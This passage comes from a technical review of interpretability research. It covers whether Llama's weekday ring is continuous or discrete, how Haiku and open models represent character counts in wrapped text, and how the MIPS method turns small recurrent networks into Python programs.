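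To steer from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the curve and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. The probability passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Along a straight line between the same two averages, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. On a measure of how far each path's outputs strayed from the curve of ordinary outputs, the curved paths scored 0.34 and the straight ones 0.93. The comparison isn't quite even, because on the curved paths they replaced only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of each question's own activation, whereas on the straight paths they replaced the entire activation with an average.

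Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, fixing a sequence of outputs from one day to another and using an optimiser to find activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The optimised path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. They conclude that the two curves reflect one underlying conceptual structure, and that good steering depends on finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

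### What the fit cannot show

The spline passes exactly through the seven averages, as it would through any seven points. In each dimension, it has seven cubic pieces with four coefficients each, which makes 28 unknowns. Each piece has to pass through the days at its two ends, which gives 14 conditions, and the slopes and curvatures have to agree at the seven joins, which gives 14 more. These conditions have exactly one solution. If someone shuffled the days, a new spline would fit them just as well. Shuffling the numbers, by contrast, destroyed the causal effect of the number helix, so the helix test could have failed.

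Many other curves fit the averages equally well. Suppose that the seven points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Here are four ways to get from each day to the next:

| Path between neighbouring days | Error at the seven days | Distance from the centre halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.90 |
| Periodic cubic spline | 0 | 0.998 |
| Arc of the circle | 0 | 1 |
| In to the centre and out again | 0 | 0 |

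The averages are equally consistent with all of these. The researcher chooses a spline because they expect the representation to be smooth.

The same weakness affects another result. Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances along the activation curve correlate with distances along the output curve at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For weekdays, they added four interpolated points on the path between each pair of days, giving 84 interpolated points and only seven averages. The correlation is therefore mostly between one interpolation and another. In the backwards test, the target outputs between days also come from a spline.

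Steering is a better test, because the network has to run on the interpolated activations. But layer 28 is close to the output. If Monday's average makes the model predict "Monday" and Tuesday's makes it predict "Tuesday", a point halfway between them will probably produce a mixture of the two, whether or not that point represents anything.

The method is better justified when the quantity is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. They recorded its activations during 100 runs, divided the car's position into 100 narrow bins, and fitted a curve through the averages. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. The car passes through the positions between any two averages, so the curve can be compared with real activations there.

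### Steps from an early layer

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) kept the spline but intervened at an earlier layer. The experiments used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", with each of the seven days. In the main experiment, they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided questions about days because the answer must be a day, which could itself make the response look discrete. The seven day names take up 74% of the next-token probability on those questions, compared with 2% in the sentences.

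Gupta and colleagues moved round the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. This contrast grew as the layer-2 change passed through later layers. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. Gupta and colleagues argue that the smooth behaviour in Wurgaft and colleagues' earlier study reflects how close layer 28 is to the output, and so does not show that the representation is continuous. They found the same difference on that study's own questions when they compared the weekday token at layer 2 with the answer position at layer 28.

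Gupta and colleagues then measured sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the residual stream at layer 28. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, so low sensitivity could mark the places on the ring that the model uses. To do this, they estimated the overall size of the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input entry on each output entry, at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. The map for Llama has seven minima, one at each day, which stretch inwards and outwards like spokes.

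The next table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between the days than at them, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

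The effect is large only for movement along the ring, and it almost disappears in GPT-2 XL. The map of seven spokes makes the effect look larger than it is, because the map plots all directions together, and the contrast on Llama's ring is then only 12%.

The steps might also come from the output vocabulary, which contains seven day names. Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing 14 day-name tokens from the output before computing the probabilities. The signal became much smaller but kept its seven peaks, so the day names account for much of its size but not its shape. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

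### Looking for something between Monday and Tuesday

If the parts of the curve between days represent something, some input should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues had suggested the time of day as a candidate. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times and all seven days. The first principal component mostly tracked the time, while the ring of days lay in the second and third. 99.8% of the variation among the average activations for each hour was outside the plane of the ring.

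A small part of the variation does lie in that plane. As Engels and colleagues reported, early times shift a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next. But the largest shift for a clock time was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, a time just before midnight should shift a day nearly halfway to the next, or about 25°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts about as large as those from clock times.

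They also checked whether the model uses these small shifts. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and estimated the hour the model would predict. The estimate changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along a direction outside the ring that separates "late" from "early" moved it 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is the strongest result in the study, because it shows that the model represents the time of day outside the ring.

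Uncertainty might also produce points between days, for example when a flight could leave on either Monday or Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences with five levels of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They recorded the activations in layer 28 at the final full stop. As the sentences became more evenly balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence was certain. When the other day became more likely, most of them switched to that day's line.

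The uncertainty test is least clear for neighbouring days, whose clusters lie too close together to separate cleanly. These pairs also matter most, because no other day lies between them. For days two apart, the midpoint is a third day, and there is little reason to expect a sentence about Monday and Wednesday to produce the activation for Tuesday.

Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that each end in a weekday. The activations first looked continuous because those for the same day were widely scattered. The typical scatter was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 times the radius apart. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without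 turning the ring. Anyone who plots raw activations from ordinary text could easily mistake this shared shift for days sliding along the ring.

### What a defender of the continuous reading can answer

A defender should probably give up the claim that the ring is a clock, but the other results are less decisive. Steps in the output show how later layers treat the activation, and those layers could round off a quantity that is continuous at layer 2. According to earlier research, plateaus sharpen as more layers separate the change from the measurement, whatever the activation represents. Gupta and colleagues did not run the same test on a quantity known to be continuous, and they leave colour, for example, to future work, so we don't know whether a continuous curve would give a flat response.

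The comparison of layers on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions also changes which token is steered. Steering the weekday token gives the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 on, while steering the answer position has no effect until layer 18. The two positions can't really be compared at the same layer, so some of the difference between stepwise and smooth changes may come from the token position rather than the layer.

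The inputs were also fairly favourable to the discrete reading. Every sentence names a weekday, and the time-of-day and web-text tests use the activation at that name, which already specifies one of seven values. Tokens like "weekend" or "midweek" might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete and that the high sensitivity between days may partly reflect the choice of spline. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify activations the model normally produces.

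Wurgaft and colleagues' result on uncertainty only partly helps the defender. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days, which made it less certain of the answer, and averaged the activations separately for small and large additions. The averages formed a series of rings arranged like a curved cylinder. Steering round a single ring still moved through the days in order, and the outputs became less certain from one group to the next. Confidence therefore seems to vary continuously across the rings rather than between the days, much as it varies along the spokes in the smaller model.

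For weekdays, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle. Steering along the curve at a late layer may still be a good way to control the output, since it doesn't require the points between the days to mean anything.

### Whether Llama goes round the ring

Feucht and colleagues, whose 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in the previous section, find that the model adds in base ten and then converts the sum back into a day or month. They find that it does not count days by rotating around the ring, for example by starting at Friday and moving three days along.

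They looked for the ring on the last token, where the model combines the starting day with the number of days to add. The answer begins to emerge there at layer 18, but a probe can't reliably find the ring until layers 22 to 25. The ring on the token that names the starting day is present much earlier.

They also moved activations between questions about months and addition problems. When they put the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a ring of months, but they produced different numbers in this test. An activation from 6 + 8 made the model answer "February" to a question about months.

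The errors support this account. Going round a circle is no harder from November than from January, so a model that rotates should make no more errors when the answer passes the end of the year. Llama makes many more:

| Task | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

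The table gives the share of correct answers, counting Monday and January as 1. For weekdays, the drop after a single pass is small. Weekdays are also the messiest case in the study because the model's numbering of them is unclear. One experiment works best if Monday is 5, and another if Saturday is 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues can't explain this, but they are confident that the model uses the same adding neurons for days.

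This need not conflict with the results of Engels and colleagues, who changed answers by moving the activation on the starting day's token from one day's position on the circle to another's. Their intervention shows that the plane encodes which day it is, but it would work equally well if the model then looked up a number for that day and added. The two studies also used different models, and Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not carry over to other models.

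Their account could be written as a short program that looks up the day's number, adds, divides by seven and keeps the remainder, and looks up the name. This program would answer every weekday question correctly, but Llama gets 71% of them right, so the program would need a faulty remainder step to match the model. Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama performs that step.

### Reading a drawing of a ring

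A drawing of seven labelled points in a ring shows that neighbouring days have similar activations and that Sunday is next to Monday. The order is informative because seven points can be joined in 360 different loops, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop through the days' average activations follows the calendar in every ring they fitted. The drawing doesn't establish that the line between the points represents anything, or that the network moves along it to count days.

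The ring may also be a small part of the activity. In the clock-time sentences, the two components containing the ring accounted for 25% of the variation, and another component, which tracked the time of day, accounted for almost 20%. A plot of only the ring would leave out the model's representation of the time of day.

With only seven values, simpler formats work nearly as well as a curve. The seven averages form a table of 448 numbers in the 64-dimensional space, and the spline adds no information to it. The label "day of the week, in a repeating order" describes most of what the ring represents without suggesting that there are values between the days. If a researcher draws the curve, the same plot should include the individual activations, so that readers can see which parts of the curve have data near them.

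## Character counts in wrapped text: tuning curves, projections and labels side by side

The number of characters since the last line break takes nearly every whole-number value up to the width of the line, so a curve for it can have data all along its length. A curve for weekdays can't, because ordinary text has no values between one day and the next. Researchers have also published tuning curves, projections and labels for the same character-count features, which makes the formats easier to compare.

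### Where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits. A person can see the margin, but a language model receives a list of token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a text wrapped at 50 characters that ends with the unfinished 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The completion "aluminum." needs ten more characters, counting the space before it, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50 instead, "tin" would fit.

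For its systematic measurements, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At each width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

### What the plots of Haiku show

A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that storing the count along a single direction would work badly. Neighbouring counts have to differ by more than the noise, so with 150 counts along one direction, the activation for 150 would have to be enormous compared with the activation for 1. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the activations stay about the same size.

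Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For each feature, they computed a tuning curve, which shows the feature's average activation, as a fraction of its maximum, at each character count. The count includes the token's own characters. The ten position features stood out because their curves were smooth and varied strongly with the count. Their ranges overlap, so about two of them are active at most counts. On the word "called" in the example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

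For the projections, Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged the whole residual stream at layer 2 for each count and applied PCA to the resulting 150 vectors. The first six components capture 95% of the variance. They drew these as two three-dimensional plots. In the plot of components 1 to 3, the points form something like a helix, and in the plot of components 4 to 6, the curve twists in a more complicated way. Neither plot has an axis for the count, so a reader has to follow it along the curve by colour.

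Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone and plotting them in the same space gives a curve that closely follows the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of nearly the same activity.

### Testing the count

Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses this activity. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the activation to zero along the top components in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

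In the second test, they changed the count itself by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They did this on the last two tokens of the aluminum example, at three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. Every substituted value was an average over real tokens with that count, so this test avoids the interpolation used in steering between weekdays.

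The projections were most useful for explaining how Haiku detects the end of a line. An attention head compares a vector from the current token with one from each earlier token, and takes information from the tokens that match best. Haiku represents the line width on the line-break tokens, along a separate curve from the character count. In the residual stream, the vector for a given count best matches the vector for the same width, but only weakly, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the weights of one head act on both vectors, the similarity is close to 1, and the best match is a width slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. In a three-dimensional plot, the head's weights twist one curve until it lines up with the other, a few characters ahead.

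One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the distances. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented along perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this plane had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

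The ten features can describe the same comparison, but only as a long list of interactions between pairs of features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". Here, a picture of a rotation is accurate and much easier to remember. However, someone first has to find out which variable the curve represents, which Gurnee and colleagues say takes a lot of researchers' time.

### The same curve in open models

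In February 2026, T-Tech repeated the analysis on models that anyone can download. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters. Linear probes recovered the position best from layer 5 in Llama3.1-8B (R² = 0.791) and layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B (R² = 0.868). In all seven models they probed, the best layer came after the first two, whereas Haiku's count was already clear after layer 1.

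The curve also takes up fewer dimensions. In Llama, the first three components of the averaged activations account for 97.1% of the variance, and the first six account for 98.0%. In Gemma-2-9B, the first three account for 93.9%.

GPT-2 gave much weaker results. Its best probe reached an R² of 0.363, and three components explained 78.8% of the variance. GPT-2 models of four sizes also did badly at the task, predicting between 12.3% and 19.7% of the line breaks correctly. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% correctly, although it is smaller than GPT-2-XL, the best of the four. T-Tech suggest that the difference comes from how much formatted text each model was trained on, but they did not test this directly.

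They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how much each feature's tuning curve varied along the line. Feature 126269 in Llama, which ranked fourth, peaks near position 62, and feature 44341 in Gemma peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line in all three models, although GPT-2's curves are less clean and its features tend to peak near the edges. Projecting the averages onto the directions of the selected features reproduced the curve well in Llama and Gemma but less well in GPT-2.

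T-Tech reproduced the features and the shape of the curve, but they ran no interventions, so they did not reproduce the evidence that a model uses them to break lines.

### Why the labels missed it

T-Tech bases its conclusion that automatic labels misdescribe position features on a side-by-side display of each feature's tuning curve and label. It gives no score for the mismatch, and its curves come only from text it wrapped itself. Some labels may be correct for ordinary web text, where the features could have another role.

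A simpler reason to expect bad labels for these features is that excerpts don't display a character count. An explainer that reads twenty passages with one highlighted token in each would have to count the characters before each token and notice that the totals agree. People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks but could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they measured the features on text wrapped at known widths.

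Even correct labels for every feature would not describe the curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how autoencoders divide up a manifold. In capture, the tidiest outcome, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths act as coordinates. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve and few overlap. In dilution, many redundant features are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

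Researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B and rebuilt manifolds for concepts such as years, colours and temperature, adding one feature at a time in order of how much each improved the result. Accuracy kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, so they classified the autoencoders as diluted. In the manifold for years, some features followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. "Years ending in 7" would be an accurate label for a feature of the first kind, but a reader who saw only that label would have no reason to suspect that the feature was part of a curve.

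Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why automatic labelling is difficult, but they did not measure how much it lowers label scores. Their account also suggests that two training runs could divide the same curve differently, in which case labels from one run would not apply to the other. This seems to be a small problem for Haiku, at least, since Gurnee and colleagues found very similar tuning curves in dictionaries of three sizes.

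One remedy is to label groups of features. Engels and colleagues found the ring of weekdays by grouping features with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping by direction did not separate the features for colours, days and temperature. Grouping features by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other worked better. It recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct. For a group like the one containing feature 126269, the natural explanation would be one label, "characters since the last line break", with all the tuning curves on one plot.

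### What a tuning curve leaves open

A tuning curve depends on the quantity plotted on the horizontal axis. Because T-Tech wrapped everything at 150 characters, a token at position 62 is also about 88 characters from the end of the line. Feature 126269 could track either number, and its curve would look the same. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the line width, and found separate features for the characters remaining.

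Varying the width causes a different problem. A count of 140 can occur only in lines at least that wide, so the averages at high counts come from wide text alone, while those at low counts include every width. A single curve averaged over all widths would also make three of the features that Gurnee and colleagues examined look almost identical. All three are active from about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at every width, another responds more strongly in wide lines and the third is strongest near the end of the line.

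Tuning curves and projections also contain different information. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that the tuning curves of a whole population of neurons in the brain determine the distance between any two patterns of activity, and so determine the shape of the manifold. But the shape doesn't determine the tuning curves. If one neuron's activity follows the cosine of an angle and another's follows the sine, their joint activity traces a circle. Shifting both curves by 45° moves each neuron's peak but leaves the circle the same, so a picture of the circle can't show where either neuron peaks.

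For autoencoder features, the tuning curves do not quite determine the shape of the representation. Each feature adds its own direction to the residual stream, and these directions overlap, so one also needs to know the directions.

This affects how much we can learn about the network from the ten humps in Haiku. The six principal components describe almost the same 150 points, and they also have tuning curves, which rise and fall several times along the line. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten features canonical "in some sense" because dictionaries of different sizes yield similar features. But training favours having few active features, which in turn favours features that each cover a short stretch of the line, and this could explain the similarity. The interventions can't show whether the ten features are canonical, because they replaced the whole six-dimensional activity and would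 have worked the same way whichever features were used to describe it.

### How many dimensions a picture can hold

Narrow tuning curves produce manifolds that no flat drawing can represent well. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the number of principal components needed for a population of identical, evenly spaced bell curves. If σ is the width of each bell (its standard deviation) as a fraction of the whole range, then 95% of the variance needs about

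```
0.44 / σ
```

components. The exact result is for a variable that forms a loop, but it holds approximately for one with two ends.

Haiku's six components correspond to a σ of about 0.07, or 11 characters on a line of 150. Llama's three components correspond to a σ of about 22 characters. These equivalents are rough, because Haiku's ranges widen along the line and the feature directions overlap. They suggest that Llama's plot looks simpler because its features are broader and locate the position less precisely. A model with features only 2 characters wide would need about 33 components, and a plot of the first three would show about a seventh of the variance.

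The number of dimensions also multiplies when features respond to combinations of quantities. If a population represents both character count and line width, and each alone needs six components, De and Chaudhuri's analysis gives about 36 for the two together. Haiku has some such features, as described above. The 95% figure for six components applies to activity averaged over all line widths, which removes the variation with width.

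The averaging also hides the scatter among individual tokens. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, had a typical error of 5 characters on Haiku's activations. The projection shows only one point per count, so a reader can't see that a token at position 60 often has activity closer to the average for 55 or 65.

### Waves that come from PCA

PCA can produce a twisting curve from very plain data, so such a curve in a projection is not necessarily a discovery about the network. Smooth signals that are shifted copies of one another have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In a simulation in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six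 neurons had identical bell-shaped responses at random delays, and plotting the first two principal components gave a horseshoe.

The horseshoe appears because the similarity between two positions depends mainly on how far apart they are. The directions of greatest variation in such data are approximately waves, and the slowest waves come first. On a line with two ends, the first component is roughly half a wave, going from high at one end to low at the other, and the second is roughly one full wave. Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe.

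This bears on the periods that T-Tech report. They plotted each position on the first two components, measured its angle around the centre, and fitted a straight line to the angle. The period is the number of characters per full turn at the fitted slope. T-Tech give it in tokens, but the positions are character counts. The last row of the table shows the result of the same procedure for a half wave and a full wave of equal height on a line of 150 characters, with no network involved.

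| | Steps turning the same way | Average turn per character | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 99.2% | 1.94° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 1.90° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.0% | 1.76° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 57.7% | 1.82° | 177.1 | 0.894 |
| Half wave and full wave | 100% | 1.81° | 170 | 0.987 |

The two waves reproduce most of the pattern. If the full wave has a smaller amplitude than the half wave, as it usually does in PCA, the fitted period rises from 170 towards 200. The three stronger models have somewhat shorter periods than that, so their curves bend further and come closer to closing. But Llama's average turn adds up to only about 289° over the line, or four fifths of a circle, so the curve never completes a cycle and its period of 155 is an extrapolation.

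Only 57.7% of GPT-2's steps turn the same way, which is close to chance, yet it still has a fitted period of 177 and an R² of 0.894. A period near the line length is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks position, and no evidence of a clock-like mechanism. T-Tech also note that some models rotate clockwise and others anticlockwise. The direction has no meaning, because the sign of each PCA component is arbitrary and flipping one sign reverses the rotation.

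The same mathematics applies to Haiku, as Gurnee and colleagues recognise. Simple waves account for at most 10% less of the variance in their curve than the same number of principal components. In Haiku, though, some of the waviness is present before any projection. The similarity between the directions of two features falls below zero as their ranges move apart, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern arises whenever many vectors that should resemble only their neighbours have to share a few dimensions. The helix is then a sign of this crowding, and the evidence that Haiku uses the count comes from the interventions.

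For the open models, repeating the PCA on the same activations using only positions 0 to 74 could distinguish the two explanations with little extra compute. If the fitted period stays near 155, it is a property of the model. If it drops to around 85, it comes from the length of the range the researcher chose to analyse.

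## Small recurrent networks rewritten as Python programs

Any short description of how a network stores a number on a curve leaves some error. Some small networks store whole numbers more simply, on an evenly spaced grid, and researchers have turned these networks into short programs that get every test answer right.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced an automatic method for this in February 2024. They call it MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It works on recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network computes

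```
h_new = f(h_old, x)
y     = g(h_new)
```

where x is the input item, y is the output item, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. No language model writes any of the code, unlike in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), where one proposes approximate programs for attention heads. MIPS gets its formulas from clustering, regression and brute-force search, and a fixed template supplies the loop.

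### The four steps

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five copies of each size it tries and accepts a size if one copy gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.

The weights of such a network usually look random. One reason is that the hidden state can be stretched, rotated or skewed without changing any output, provided the weights in f and g undo the change. In the second step, MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

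The third step turns the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. MIPS runs the network on the training examples, collects the hidden states, and looks for a grid such that every state satisfies

```
h = A·k + b
```

where k is a list of whole numbers, and A and b are the same for all states. For a hidden state with a single number, suppose the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so A is 1.5, b is 0.2, and the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The 3 is missing because no training example produced it. With several hidden numbers, the method works with areas and volumes instead of gaps.

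Real states never lie exactly on a grid, so MIPS has to allow some error. But a fine enough grid fits any set of points, so MIPS tries many tolerances and keeps the grid with the shortest description, counting both the size of the whole numbers and the remaining error.

If the states form two, four or eight clusters instead, MIPS can treat them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for four clusters and 40,320 for eight, but about 21 trillion for sixteen.

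Now f and g are lookup tables that give the new state and the output for each old state and input. The last step uses symbolic regression to replace these tables with short formulas. For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, and if that fails, it searches all expressions of up to six symbols. For bits, it can always list the input combinations that give 1 and join them with "or". If only the number of 1s matters, it also tries a formula in terms of their sum and keeps the shorter one.

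### Binary addition from hidden state to code

In the addition task, the network reads two ten-digit binary numbers, one digit of each at a time, starting from the ones place. The smallest network that MIPS found has a hidden state of two real numbers. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these states and saw four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the output digit and the carry.

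With four states and four possible input pairs, the table for f has 16 rows. The old output digit doesn't affect the next state, so only the old carry and the two input digits matter, and they matter only through how many of them are 1:

| 1s among the carry and the two digits | New output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is 1 when the count is odd, which is the "exclusive or" of the three bits, written ^ in Python. The new carry is 1 when the count is more than 1. With clearer variable names, the finished program is:

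```python
def add(s, t):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    output = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit, carry = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i], carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        output.append(digit)
    return output
```

For 6 + 3, the program receives the digits 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0. It outputs 1 with no carry, 0 with a carry, 0 with a carry, and then 1. Read from the largest place down, this is 1001, or 9. Children learn this method for adding on paper, and engineers call it a ripple-carry adder.

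### Which tasks it solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, such as running sums, parity (whether a count is odd or even) and simple physics simulations. They left out any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write the programs itself. The two had 19 solved tasks in common, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

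These scores don't show whether MIPS or GPT-4 Turbo is better at writing programs. GPT-4 Turbo saw one input list and one output list of ten items each and had three attempts. The network behind each MIPS program trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 million examples. Michaud and colleagues say that the benchmark could never show that MIPS outperforms a language model, and that they only wanted to know whether MIPS solves some tasks a language model doesn't. Language models have also become much better at writing code since GPT-4 Turbo.

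Most of the solved tasks are easy. In 19 of the 32 programs, every formula is linear. These programs do things like repeat the number three places back or add up the last seven. The other 13 include binary addition, several parity tasks and addition modulo 3. None of the 32 networks has more than seven numbers in its hidden state, whereas GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096. The five tasks that needed a hidden state of more than seven numbers all went unsolved.

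Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorts the grid, so the lookup table has a few wrong entries. A person could often guess the rule anyway, but symbolic regression needs every entry to fit. In other networks, such as those that output the most common number so far, the hidden state holds a continuous quantity, so there is no grid to find.

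The limit of six symbols may explain some other failures. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. In base 3, the output digit is the remainder of (carry + s + t) after division by 3, and the search would need seven symbols to write that. But MIPS also failed on addition modulo 4, which needs only five symbols, so the limit can't explain every failure.

### Exact programs that are hard to read

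MIPS counts a task as solved if the program gets the task right, even if its output differs from the network's raw output. For example, the network for bitwise AND should output 1 only if both input bits are 1. It has no nonlinear layer, so the best it can do is output about −0.25 if neither bit is 1, 0.25 if one is, and 0.75 if both are. These outputs are correct only after rounding. Michaud and colleagues report a loss of 0.0303 for this network, which is what an error of 0.25 on every input would give.

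The program for this network is also surprisingly long. It keeps two bits of state, and one of its formulas joins six clauses with "or", although the task needs only `s[i] and t[i]`. The program is correct, but a reader would have to work through the cases to recognise AND.

Grid coordinates cause a similar problem because they aren't unique. The whole numbers still describe the same grid if they are all shifted by the same amount or their signs are reversed. In the program that adds the last two numbers, for example, one variable holds 99 minus the current number. Simplifying the network beforehand can make the program much easier to understand. Michaud and colleagues show two exact programs that add the last five numbers. In the one made without the simplification step, the variables start at values like 198 and 483 and mix with one another at every step. In the other, five variables hold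 the last five numbers, and the output is their sum.

Michaud and colleagues also proved that the binary adder program is correct for all pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, about a million in total. They translated it into Dafny, a language in which a computer checks proofs about code, and added the necessary annotations by hand. The proof applies only to the program, and the claim that the network does the same thing still rests on tests.

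### When the states don't form a grid

Replacing a hidden state with the nearest grid point is safe when every state near that point leads to the same next point and the same answer. Small errors then don't build up across steps, and a program with whole-number variables gives the same answers as the network. In the linear tasks, the grid comes from the whole-number inputs. The network multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results, so every state is a whole-number combination of a few fixed vectors.

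If the quantity is continuous, there is no finite lookup table. Rounding the states to a grid would introduce errors that could grow at each step. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding real-valued variables to the programs but did not do so.

Having separate states isn't enough either. The 100 vectors that GPT-J uses for the numbers 0 to 99 are distinct points, but they lie on a helix, so the step from one number to the next keeps changing direction, whereas on a grid it would always be the same. The weekdays form seven clusters, but these lie on a ring and their number isn't a power of two. MIPS has no formula for either shape. If the network worked step by step, one could still make a table of which state follows which. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the journal version of the study, cites research going back to 1995 that extracted such tables, called finite state machines, from recurrent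 networks. The tables are exact, but they grow with the number of states and don't show any arithmetic behind them.

### Transformers designed for extraction

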